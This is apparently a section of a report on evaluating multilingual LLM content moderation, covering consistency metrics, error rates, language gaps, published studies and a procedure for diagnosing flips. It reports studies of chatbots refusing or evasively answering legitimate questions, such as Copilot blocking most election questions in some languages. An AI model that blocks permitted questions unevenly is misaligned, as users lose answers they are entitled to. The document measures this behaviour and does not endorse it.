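Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models to choose the better of two chatbot answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same question. He chose answers of similar quality, so easier comparisons would probably produce fewer changes.

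Yagubyan's figure can't be compared directly with a flip rate between two languages. If 14% of runs on a question go against the majority, two runs picked at random will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduces the problem. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B's refusal flip rate fell from 23.6% at a temperature of 1 to 5.1% at 0. Friedrich and colleagues generated their chatbot replies with random sampling, so some of QwQ's mismatches may have had little to do with language.

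The platform should therefore run every case twice in each language and subtract the average flip rate within the languages from the rate between them:

Excess = F(A,B) − ½ × (F(A,A) + F(B,B))

Suppose repeating A in the invented test changes 3% of decisions and repeating B changes 5%, an average of 4%. The excess is then 12% − 4% = 8 percentage points, the equivalent of 40 cases.

Suppose the runs are independent and the model removes a case with probability p in language A and q in language B. Two runs in different languages disagree with probability p + q − 2pq, two runs in A with probability 2p(1 − p), and two in B with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves an excess of (p − q)², which is zero only when the model is equally likely to remove both versions. Squaring makes moderate differences look small. If the model removes A's version 90%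 of the time and B's 60%, the excess for that case is only 0.09.

Mukherjee and colleagues divide agreement between languages by agreement within a language, instead of subtracting one from the other. In the invented test, this ratio would be 0.88 / 0.96 = 0.92. They gave AI agents the same tasks in 41 languages, ran every task twice, and compared the sequences of tools the agents chose. At a temperature of 0, four larger models all scored between 0.71 and 0.73. When the researchers ranked the same models by the uncorrected drop in agreement, the order nearly reversed between two temperature settings. The scores describe agents' choice of tools and may not carry over to moderation, but uncorrected rankings of moderation models could mislead in the same way.

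Matched posts differ in wording as well as language, so running identical text twice still understates ordinary variation. Kumar measured the effect of wording by rewording the English items, for example by translating them into Finnish and back, and checking which of the two sentences in each item ten small models rated more likely. The models typically made the same choice for 70% of items after rewording, compared with between 54% (Swahili) and 63% (Spanish) after translation, so most of the instability was already present in English. A platform can set a similar, stricter baseline by having native speakers write two versions of each case in the same language.

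### Agreement corrected for chance

Chance agreement can inflate a model's consistency just as it inflates agreement between annotators. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the invented test, the model makes the same decision on 440 of 500 cases, so pₒ is 0.88. It removes 21% of posts in A and 15% in B. It would remove both versions by chance in 3.15% of cases (0.21 × 0.15) and allow both in 67.15% (0.79 × 0.85), so pₑ is 0.703. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.703) / (1 − 0.703), or about 0.60.

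The Swiss votes show why correcting for chance matters. Grok and Qwen each gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of referendums, but Grok voted no on nearly everything. Given how often each model voted yes in each language, unrelated answers would have matched on about 61% of referendums for Grok and 12% for Qwen, so Qwen's consistency is much harder to explain by chance.

Like alpha, kappa drops when one label is rare, so comparing it across tests with different shares of violations is misleading. Each row of the next table has 500 cases and 60 flips, 45 in one direction and 15 in the other.

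| Removes both versions | Removes neither | Flip rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 435 | 12% | 0.09 |
| 60 | 380 | 12% | 0.60 |
| 220 | 220 | 12% | 0.76 |

The platform should report kappa alongside the flip rate and the share of posts removed, and should compare kappas only between tests with a similar mix of cases.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses Fleiss' kappa to measure consistency across more than two languages, treating each language as a separate rater. It warns that a judge can be highly consistent because it makes the same mistakes in every language. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), for example, the basic model judge was most consistent, with a kappa of 0.55, on a test set where its accuracy was only 56%. On the set where it was most accurate of the six, at 74%, its kappa was 0.24.

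### Wrongful removals and missed violations

Reference decisions show which of the model's consistent decisions are wrong. In the hypothetical test, the policy forbids 80 of the 500 cases and allows the other 420.

| Model's decision | Policy forbids the post | Policy allows the post |
|---|---|---|
| Removes both versions | 50 | 10 |
| Removes only A's version | 12 | 33 |
| Removes only B's version | 3 | 12 |
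| Removes neither | 15 | 365 |

Each language needs two error rates:

Wrongful removal rate = allowed posts removed / all allowed posts

Missed violation rate = forbidden posts left up / all forbidden posts

| | Language A | 95% interval | Language B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 43 of 420 (10.2%) | 7.7% to 13.5% | 22 of 420 (5.2%) | 3.5% to 7.8% |
| Missed violations | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 14.7% to 32.8% | 27 of 80 (33.8%) | 24.3% to 44.6% |

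Because the model is stricter in A, it removes more legitimate posts there but also catches more violations. It makes 110 errors in total. Sixty of them appear as flips, since a flip on a settled case always means that one of the two decisions is wrong. The other 50 come from 25 cases in which the model makes the same mistake in both languages, so they don't affect the flip rate. The platform could reach a flip rate of zero by copying A's decisions to B, but this would nearly double wrongful removals in B.

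The rate of wrongful removals and the rate of missed violations can each mislead on their own. A keyword filter that recognises no words in a language will never wrongly remove a post in that language, as Sabadin and colleagues found with Hindi written in Latin letters, but it will also miss every violation.

The false-alarm and miss rates also depend on the prompt. *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one set of cases, Gemma-2-9B's false alarms fell from 26% to 4%, while its misses rose from 6% to 46%. The model is old, but the platform should still repeat its measurements with a reworded prompt before attributing a difference to language.

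### Ranking quality

A model can recognise violations equally well in two languages and still make different errors, because its scores run higher in one of them. If the model gives each post a probability of violating the policy, the area under the curve (AUC) measures how well those probabilities separate violations from allowed posts:

AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen violation and s⁻ is the score of a randomly chosen allowed post. An AUC of 1 means every violation scores higher than every allowed post, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

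Suppose two violations score 0.9 and 0.7 in language A, and two allowed posts score 0.4 and 0.2. In language B, the violations score 0.5 and 0.4, and the allowed posts score 0.2 and 0.1. The AUC is 1 in both languages, but a platform that removes posts scoring 0.6 or more catches both violations in A and neither in B. A lower threshold for B would fix this. If the AUC in B were close to 0.5, no threshold would help, and the platform would need a better model or more context in the prompt.

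AUC is therefore a poor guide to the decisions users receive. It also gives weight to thresholds that no platform would use, such as one that removes half of all harmless posts. For models that return only a label, the platform needs the probability the model assigned to that label.

Sabadin and colleagues compare a model's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers on the same cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of allowed posts left alone, and for yes-or-no decisions it equals AUC. In the invented test, the model's balanced accuracy is 83.6% in A and 80.5% in B, so the model differs between the two languages more in strictness than in how well it tells violations from allowed posts.

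Using human annotators' performance as the standard adjusts for languages whose test cases are harder, but that standard can also be too easy to meet. In French, the annotators labelled 55% of the officially harmless cases as hateful, and their balanced accuracy against the official labels was only 0.70. Three guard models met that standard, and Sabadin and colleagues attribute this to the disputed cases rather than to particular skill in French.

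### The language gap

The language gap is the difference in error rate between the worst-served language and the best-served one:

G = max(e₁, …, eₖ) − min(e₁, …, eₖ)

Here e₁ to eₖ are the error rates in k languages. The platform calculates one gap for wrongful removals and another for missed violations. In the invented test, these gaps are 5 and 11.3 percentage points.

The gap is easy to understand, but it exaggerates differences, because it picks out the two most extreme results. Suppose a model's true error rate is exactly 10% in ten languages, and the platform tests 100 cases in each. Random variation gives each measured rate a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest and lowest of ten such measurements are typically about three standard deviations apart, so the platform should expect a gap of around 9 points even though the model serves every language equally well. Sabadin and colleagues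 simulated this situation 20,000 times for each combination of languages and cases:

| Languages | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

(Expected gap in percentage points when the true error rate is 10% in every language.)

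Adding languages widens the expected gap, so a platform that extends its test from five languages to twenty may appear to have become less fair.

The bootstrap, a common way to put a margin of error on such a figure, repeatedly draws new samples from the test results and records how much the figure varies. It fails when the figure is a maximum minus a minimum. That difference can't be negative, so in the simulations the intervals never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

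Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead:

1. Calculate the observed gap.
2. Pool the results from all languages, each marked as an error or not, and deal them out again at random. Each language keeps its original number of cases.
3. Calculate the gap in the shuffled data, and repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the average shuffled gap as the gap expected under equal service. The share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the observed one is the p-value.

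If ten languages were tested on 100 cases each and the average error rate was 10%, a gap of 12 points between the highest and lowest error rates would be less than 3 points larger than the gap expected from chance. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten.

Posts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so the shuffling should move them as a group. One of the test suites that Sabadin and colleagues used had only about 20 templates per language for implicit hate, which made the expected gap about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with independent cases. When every case has a version in every language, it also makes sense to shuffle results only among versions of the same case, since some cases are hard in every language. Kumar's test for pairs of languages similarly reverses the sign of each item's difference at random, repeating this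 20,000 times.

The number of cases determines which gaps the platform can detect. At a base error rate of 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 points higher than the rest. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. Errors on allowed posts and on violations are measured separately, so a test of ten languages would need 200 of each per language, or 4,000 cases in total. The smaller difference would require 16,000. The invented test has plenty of allowed posts but only 80 violations, too few to measure the gap in missed violations reliably.

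A platform can also narrow the gap by making more errors in its best-served language. It should therefore publish the error rate of the worst-served language, with its confidence interval, alongside the observed gap, the gap expected if all languages were served equally well, and the p-value.

### Agreement within and between groups of people

A gap in the model's error rates may partly reflect the people who made the reference decisions. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed a way to check whether a group of annotators shares a view that outsiders do not. Their group association index divides agreement inside the group by agreement between the group and everyone else:

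GAI = C(within) / C(between)

The index divides agreement within a group by agreement between its members and outsiders. The first can be measured with Krippendorff's alpha, and the second with a similar measure that pairs each member's label with an outsider's. A value of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference, and a value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To test whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the annotators' demographic profiles and recalculate the index.

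They applied this to the ratings of offensive comments that Davani and colleagues had collected in 21 countries.

| Region | Agreement within | Agreement between | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Indian cultural region | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
| Region around China | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |

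Two very low levels of agreement can produce an index that looks substantial, as they did with the 1.36, so the platform should always report both levels. A group with an index of 1 can also be divided internally. In the region around China, the index was 2.23 for people over 50 and 0.41 for those between 30 and 50.

Before scoring the model, the platform can calculate the index for its annotation teams in A and B, using their answers about what the policy requires. If agreement is high both within and between teams, the reference decisions are comparable. If each team agrees internally but not with the other, the cases may not match, or the teams may read a clause differently. If agreement is low everywhere, the labels are too unreliable to support any conclusion about the model's language gap.

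### Reporting unsettled cases

The model's answers to unsettled cases do not count as errors, but they can still be inconsistent. Suppose the platform also has 40 unsettled matched cases, such as posts that demand a lawful execution, and the model can now answer UNCLEAR.

| Model's label | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| REMOVE | 22 | 6 |
| ALLOW | 8 | 20 |
| UNCLEAR | 10 | 14 |

Both columns are defensible, but the model is resolving an open question against speakers of A. A separate table and flip rate for these cases show this.

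With three labels, some flips are also more serious than others. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which tests how typing errors and similar noise affect models that detect bias, separates changes from neutral to biased, from biased to neutral, and from one direction of bias to the other. A platform can similarly separate flips between REMOVE and ALLOW, which give two users opposite outcomes, from flips to or from UNCLEAR, where a person decides one user's post and the model decides the other's.

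Evaluations should also report the share of UNCLEAR answers on settled cases. A model can lower both error rates by answering UNCLEAR on difficult posts. If it does this mostly in B, B's error rates will look better, but B's users will wait longer for a decision.

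## What tests of current models show, and why decisions differ

Many studies test safety models in several languages, but few directly test whether a model applies a platform's written policy evenly across them. To do that, a study must give the model the policy along with the content. More often, the model applies harm categories it learned in training. Other studies record when a chatbot refuses to answer its users. Both of these kinds of study can still show which languages a model reads badly, and whose views it may fall back on when a policy leaves room for interpretation.

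### Tests with a supplied policy

An ideal test would keep a detailed policy fixed and change only the language of the post. At least two published tests come close. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, guardrails scored chatbot answers in English and Farsi under the same policies. But the chatbots wrote a separate answer in each language, so a difference in scores could come from the answers.

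*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) tested five models on about 4,500 social media posts, first in Urdu and then in English translation. Every prompt contained the same very short policy, which defined "hate" as targeting a person or group with hatred, "offensive" as rude or insulting without attacking an identity, and "normal" as neither.

| Model | Label changed with the language | Harmful in English but normal in Urdu |
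|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The last column counts posts that a model labelled hateful or offensive in English but neither in Urdu. They make up less than a seventh of GPT-4o's label changes. In the rest, GPT-4o either switched between "hate" and "offensive", which makes no difference to a platform that removes both, or labelled a post harmful only in Urdu, which may lead to a wrongful removal.

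Translation probably caused some of the changes. Each model had translated the posts itself, so Kara-Isitt and colleagues repeated the test on 125 posts with two outside translation systems and the three larger models. Labels changed between Urdu and English for 12% to 15% of posts with Google Translate and for 19% to 25% with NLLB-200, an open translation model. A model's labels for the two English versions of the same post differed 14% to 23% of the time, about as often as its labels for the Urdu and English versions.

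The study also does not report a flip rate for repeated runs in Urdu alone, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the rest. Language still seems to have had some effect, because the mix of labels shifted significantly for all five models.

A stable label can also be wrong. In 1,216 cases, the original annotators labelled a post hateful and all five models labelled it normal in Urdu. Nobody has reviewed these cases to determine who was right. In the pilot, one post that annotators had labelled hateful was defending a religious minority.

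BabelSafe, from Zhao and colleagues, and the Nemotron tests by Singh and colleagues vary more than the language. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. It examines whether AI agents in places such as bank lobbies and airports follow one policy in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. Its test inputs share an intent and a risk rather than exact wording, as matched moderation cases should. But it judges the agents' own answers, not their decisions about other people's posts.

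Material for a larger test already exists. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish-Sorani and Pashto. Native speakers scored them on six rights-based criteria, and the results are public. Researchers could run guardrails on this material under one fixed policy and compare the results across the five languages.

### gpt-oss-safeguard's scores by language

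OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by language on MMMLU, a general-knowledge test professionally translated into 14 languages. OpenAI says the results do not directly measure how well the model classifies content under a supplied policy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the lowest and highest reasoning settings.

| Language | 120b, low | 120b, high | 20b, low | 20b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
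| Arabic | 79.0 | 82.1 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Bengali | 76.9 | 80.2 | 73.1 | 78.0 |
| Chinese | 81.2 | 83.5 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| French | 82.6 | 84.4 | 77.3 | 80.7 |
| German | 81.5 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
| Hindi | 79.0 | 81.6 | 74.5 | 79.4 |
| Indonesian | 81.5 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 80.4 |
| Italian | 82.3 | 84.7 | 77.8 | 81.1 |
| Japanese | 80.8 | 83.0 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| Korean | 79.7 | 82.8 | 74.0 | 78.8 |
| Portuguese | 82.0 | 84.6 | 77.7 | 81.0 |
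| Spanish | 83.8 | 85.3 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Swahili | 67.6 | 72.7 | 55.5 | 63.5 |
| Yoruba | 55.7 | 60.2 | 46.0 | 52.6 |
| Average | 78.1 | 80.9 | 72.2 | 76.8 |

With the most reasoning, the larger model scores between 80% and 85% in twelve languages, but only 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. Extra reasoning helps more in Yoruba than in Spanish, but a large gap remains.

A model that scores poorly on exam questions in Yoruba will probably misread Yoruba posts too. A high score is weaker evidence that the model will understand posts, because exam questions use formal language, while posts are full of slang, irony and slogans.

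### Tests of built-in harm categories

Sabadin and colleagues provide the most detailed recent comparison of systems that use their own categories. In October 2026 they reported results in eleven languages for five open systems: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. They tested the systems on HateCheck, a set of short test posts about hate speech, and on its multilingual version, whose cases native speakers wrote or checked.

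In each language, the researchers took about 140 hateful posts that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. They compared these with harmless posts that resemble hate speech, such as ones that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. A system that relies on alarming words will tend to miss the first group and wrongly flag the second.

The table gives the AUC of the guard models, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native-speaking annotators on the same cases.

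| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Italian | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Mandarin | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
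| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored reliably lower than the annotators. The exceptions were the three guard models in French, where the annotators did poorly, and PolyGuard in Dutch. The keyword list and the toxicity classifier never scored above 0.64.

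The larger guard models were much better than the small one in nine languages, where the average score rose from 0.65 to 0.81. They were barely better in Arabic and no better in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew. A platform that upgraded its model because of the average score would see little or no improvement for users who write in Arabic or in Hindi with Latin letters.

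The two larger models also made different errors. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 63% of the hateful posts in Arabic and 77% in Hindi, compared with 9% to 24% in the other languages. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless posts in Arabic, more than in any other language, and still missed 16% of the hateful ones. Changing PolyGuard's threshold for Arabic could reduce one of these error rates only by raising the other.

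These results warrant caution. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin founded and runs it, Harding is a co-founder and Kingston advises it. Their paper argues for an approach the company is pursuing, although it tests none of the company's products. The researchers also used the guard models outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. They gave none of the models a hate speech policy. The posts are artificial and differ between languages, so some languages may have had harder cases.

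Qwen3Guard 8B looks far more even across languages in a different test. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares models on a multilingual benchmark of chatbot replies, where the strict version of Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 78.4 in English and 77.2 in Arabic. On the same benchmark, Llama Guard 4 fell from 66.4 in English to 46.8 in Arabic, and WildGuard fell from 74.5 to 44.4.

Harmful chatbot replies probably state the harm more openly than hate speech without slurs does, which would make them easier to recognise in any language. A good Arabic score on one kind of content is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another, so a platform needs test cases that resemble its own posts.

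### Problems with the test data

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the benchmark. Vajjala (2025), in *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, ran five safety classifiers on four datasets covering 18 languages in total. The results of all five varied widely between languages. For example, the 2-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian labelled a question about the best way to set someone on fire as harmful in English but safe in Bengali, Javanese, Korean, Swahili and Vietnamese.

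The same dataset labels "Who are the people getting married?" as a harmful prompt, so a classifier that correctly calls it safe is marked wrong. Three of the four datasets contained only prompts labelled harmful, so a model could have scored perfectly on them by flagging everything. The fourth also had safe prompts, and both Granite models flagged too many of these. The imbalance toward flagging was larger in Swahili, Thai and Hindi.

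Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety. Only eight of the 37 used only text originally written in the language being tested. Most combined native writing with translated or synthetic text. The benchmarks also tended to report averages that hid differences between languages.

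Only seven of the safety benchmarks focused mainly on languages with few digital resources, compared with nine of the ten general-ability benchmarks. This suggests that researchers know how to collect data in these languages but have rarely done so for safety.

Mustafa and Wu also rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, such as whether its harm categories reflected local conditions. These ratings are less certain than the counts, because when the second researcher rated a sample again, their scores matched exactly only 51% of the time.

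### Whose judgement the models match

If a policy does not fully define hate speech, a model has to rely on its own idea of what is hateful. To see which country's views that idea most resembles, Lee and colleagues asked models whether the posts in CREHate were hate speech, and Bui and colleagues asked the same about the memes in Multi³Hate. Both teams then compared the answers with the majority label in each country.

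| Annotators' country | GPT-4 on CREHate | GPT-4o on Multi³Hate, English memes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.6% | 75.8% |
| Britain | 79.7% | – |
| Australia | 78.0% | – |
| South Africa | 78.0% | – |
| Singapore | 74.7% | – |
| Germany | – | 72.2% |
| Mexico | – | 69.2% |
| China | – | 68.7% |
| India | – | 63.1% |

Both models agreed most with Americans. In Multi³Hate, Bui and colleagues tried 50 combinations of model, meme language and input format, and the answers matched the American labels best in 42 of them. GPT-4o agreed more with the American annotators than with the Indian ones even when the captions were in Hindi.

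The pattern in CREHate was less uniform. Two of the five models agreed most with American annotators and three with British ones, often by small margins.

In both studies, American annotators also agreed with one another more than annotators in any other country did, so their majority labels were less noisy and easier to match. To see whether this explained the result, Lee and colleagues looked only at posts on which all annotators within a country agreed. GPT-4 still matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones, so noisy labels cannot be the whole explanation.

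Telling the model which country to judge for did not bring its answers closer to those of that country's annotators. Asking GPT-4 whether a post was hateful in a particular country changed 6.5% to 8% of its answers, but its agreement with Singaporean annotators fell from 74.7% to 73.3% when the prompt named Singapore. GPT-4o's agreement with German, Mexican, Indian and Chinese annotators also fell, by 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points, when the prompt named their country.

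The researchers also found no significant benefit for the intended culture when they wrote the prompt in the target country's language. The most promising result came from Qwen2-VL, whose agreement with Indian annotators rose by 5.1 points with Hindi prompts. But its agreement with German and Chinese annotators rose even more, which suggests that the model became more accurate in general rather than better attuned to India.

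A local note gives the model new facts about a post, while a country's name does not. Lee and colleagues suggest that adding cultural background might produce different results. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so a platform should repeat the comparison with the model it plans to use. Both datasets are public.

### Refusals by chatbots

A chatbot's refusals are weaker evidence, because they concern what the chatbot itself says to its user. The largest study of this kind is *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They sent 1,118 sensitive questions and statements to 15 models in 13 languages, using connections in 12 countries, and collected more than 700,000 replies.

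The chatbots gave evasive or partial answers to 14.3% of the German prompts and 24.9% of the Zulu ones. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest gaps in training data or deliberate bias as possible causes. Their category of evasive answers also includes misinformation, so a model that is weak in Zulu could raise the figure just by making factual errors.

The location of the request and the way the model was hosted also affected replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted its replies to German political statements about 74% more often when the request came from India than when it came from Brazil. DeepSeek's model gave evasive replies 15.2% more often when the researchers ran it on their own machines than when they used the company's online service. A platform should therefore test its moderation model through the same service and from the same location it will use in practice.

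Refusals may come from a layer separate from the model. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, studied how Microsoft's Copilot handled questions about the 2024 European and American elections. They wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, had native speakers check the translations into nine other languages, and submitted each question twice. The code of Copilot's web page suggested that such a layer was blocking answers.

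Copilot blocked 93% of the English questions about the European election but only 23% of the Greek ones. For the American election, the rate ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. The size of a language did not explain the pattern, since Copilot blocked more questions in Polish than in German.

Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues retested the European questions in four languages. The share of blocked questions had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was now roughly 30% in all four. Copilot had become more consistent mainly because it blocked far less in the languages where it had blocked most. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether it should have been blocking these questions. The change came without a public explanation, so an old test result may no longer describe the service a platform is using.

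### Finding the cause of a flip

A platform can't learn from these studies why its own model treats two matching posts differently, but it can investigate by changing one part of the prompt at a time.

Suppose protesters in Country A start shortening the slogan, but the local notes list only the full version. A user posts the short form above a photograph of a peaceful march. The model removes the post but allows the matching one in Country B's language. The annotators in each country had allowed their version of the post, so the removal is a mistake.

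The platform should first run both posts several more times. If the model sometimes allows the post from Country A and sometimes removes it, the difference between the two decisions may be ordinary variation. If it removes the post every time, the platform can take the following steps.

1\. A speaker of the language **translates the post into English** twice, once literally ("Death to him") and once by its customary meaning ("Down with him"), and each translation is run through the model.

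- If the model removes only the literal version, it probably took the original literally too.
- If it removes both, the language is probably not the problem, and the platform should examine the rule.
- If it allows both, the model may be reading the original language or script badly. Supplying a translation with each post could help.

A person should write these translations, since the Urdu study showed how much the choice of translation system can affect the labels. These translations can also explain why the model missed a violation. For example, if a local idiom for killing someone literally means "send him to his grandfathers", the model may allow the literal translation but remove "kill him".

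2. The platform should start a new conversation that does not mention the policy or the earlier decision, and ask the model what the post means. Otherwise, the model may simply justify that decision.

- If it explains that the author wants the ruler killed, it does not know the local meaning.
- If it explains that protesters use the phrase to mean "down with", it has the knowledge but may not have used it when judging the post. The platform can tell it to write down the customary meaning before choosing a label.

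As with the reclaimed slurs, a good explanation is not proof that the model will decide correctly.

**3. The platform adds a local note.** The note gives the short form in its original script and explains what it means. The platform then reruns the post about the march, along with a second post that combines the same short form with the ruler's route and a request to bring guns.

- If the model allows the march and removes the second post, the missing fact was probably the cause, and the platform should keep the note.
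- If it allows both, it is treating the note as permission for anything that contains the slogan. The note should repeat that a weapon or a target's location removes the protection.
- If it still removes both, the model is removing the march even though the prompt explains the phrase. The cause may be the rule, or the model's own view of what is acceptable.

Another useful check is to add an equally long note about an unrelated phrase. If that also changes the decision, the new information did not make the difference.

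**4. The platform writes two versions of the rule.** Under one, the model must read every phrase literally, and under the other, it must read phrases as speakers ordinarily use them. The platform runs both posts through the model under each version.

- If the model removes both posts under the literal version and allows both under the other, the original wording probably let it choose a different reading in each language. The policy team should keep the reading it intended.
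- If the posts still receive different decisions, clearer wording is unlikely to be enough. The platform can try another model or send such posts to a person.

The model returns a clause number with each label. If it cites the ban on urging violence in one language and the exception for slogans in the other, the platform knows which clauses to clarify first, but not which reading is better. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the two researchers who reviewed disagreements between Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 preferred Gemma's supporting citations only 51% of the time.

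These steps assume that the policy has a correct answer. The annotators found that it had no correct answer for the post demanding a murderer's lawful execution. Rewording the rule would make the model more consistent on that post too, but only by settling a question that the policy team should decide.

Suppose the platform follows the procedure for all 60 flips in its test of 500 matched cases. The results might look like this:

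| Finding | Flips | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The decision varies between runs in one language | 20 | Lower the temperature or use the majority of several runs |
| The model does not know the local meaning | 17 | Add local notes |
| The model knows the meaning but does not use it | 8 | Make it state the meaning before deciding |
| The model reads a clause differently in each language | 11 | Clarify the clause |
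| No change to the prompt helps | 4 | Try another model or use human review |

The 17 flips caused by missing knowledge may involve only five or six phrases, so a few notes could fix them all. Clarifying a clause is riskier because it can change decisions on every post the clause applies to. The platform should make one repair at a time and rerun all 500 cases after each, including those the model got right. It should also apply the procedure to the 25 cases where the model made the same mistake in both languages.

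Finally, the platform needs to test the model on new cases that nobody used while making the repairs. A note about the short form will fix the post that prompted it, but it is more important to check whether the model can now handle the next variation on the slogan without another note.

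## Choosing which ambiguous cases the model decides and which it passes to people

The rewritten slogan rule lets the model answer UNCLEAR and pass a post to a person, but this does not ensure that people see the ambiguous cases. In the invented test, the model still answered REMOVE or ALLOW on most of the 40 cases that the policy did not settle.

A platform has to choose in advance which cases people should see, and find a way to recognise them. Each escalation takes time and money, and the reviewer may understand the post less well than the model does.

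### The case for letting the model decide

People cannot read everything that users post. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) used a small commercial model to judge about 150,000 comments for $3.80, at more than 100 comments a second. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, report costs that imply about 54 cents per human review, so human review of the same comments would have cost around $80,000. The small model was also not clearly less accurate than much larger ones. On a set of 56 comments, only the best of 14 leading models was significantly better, although such a small set could hide real differences.

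Speed matters to users too. By the time Meta restored the "marg bar Khamenei" cartoon, the event that had prompted the protests was over. While a post waits for review, the platform must provisionally show or hide it.

A single model also replaces thousands of reviewers who may each read the policy differently. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) concerned a news outlet's video of a politician addressing parliament. Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times. One human reviewer then found a violation, another did not, and specialists finally decided to leave it up. The Board agreed with the specialists because the speech was figurative and an election was approaching.

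Judges disagree as well. In *Content Moderation by LLM*, Huang (2024) counted 43 free speech cases that the United States Supreme Court decided in 20 years. At least one justice dissented in 26 of them, and seven ended in a five-to-four vote.

But a single model can repeat the same mistake everywhere. If a thousand reviewers disagree about a slogan, some of the posts stay up, whereas a model that misreads it may remove them all. Disagreement can also show that a case is hard, as the split over the Pakistani video did, while one run of a model produces a label without showing whether the case was hard. If the model handles easy posts cheaply, the platform can spend some of the savings on people to review the hard ones.

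### The case for passing cases to people

Neumann and colleagues see moderation as part of how a community governs itself. Moderators argue about edge cases, users appeal decisions, and the meaning of a rule changes as they do. A model trained on past language takes no part in this. If it applies the rules, volunteer moderators gradually lose the knowledge they need to write good ones. They may also start wording rules to suit the model, so that the limits of the software shape the community's norms.

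The platform's policy may not fully control the model either. Neumann and colleagues point out that a moderation prompt is usually one of several layers of instructions, and that the model developer's instructions take priority.

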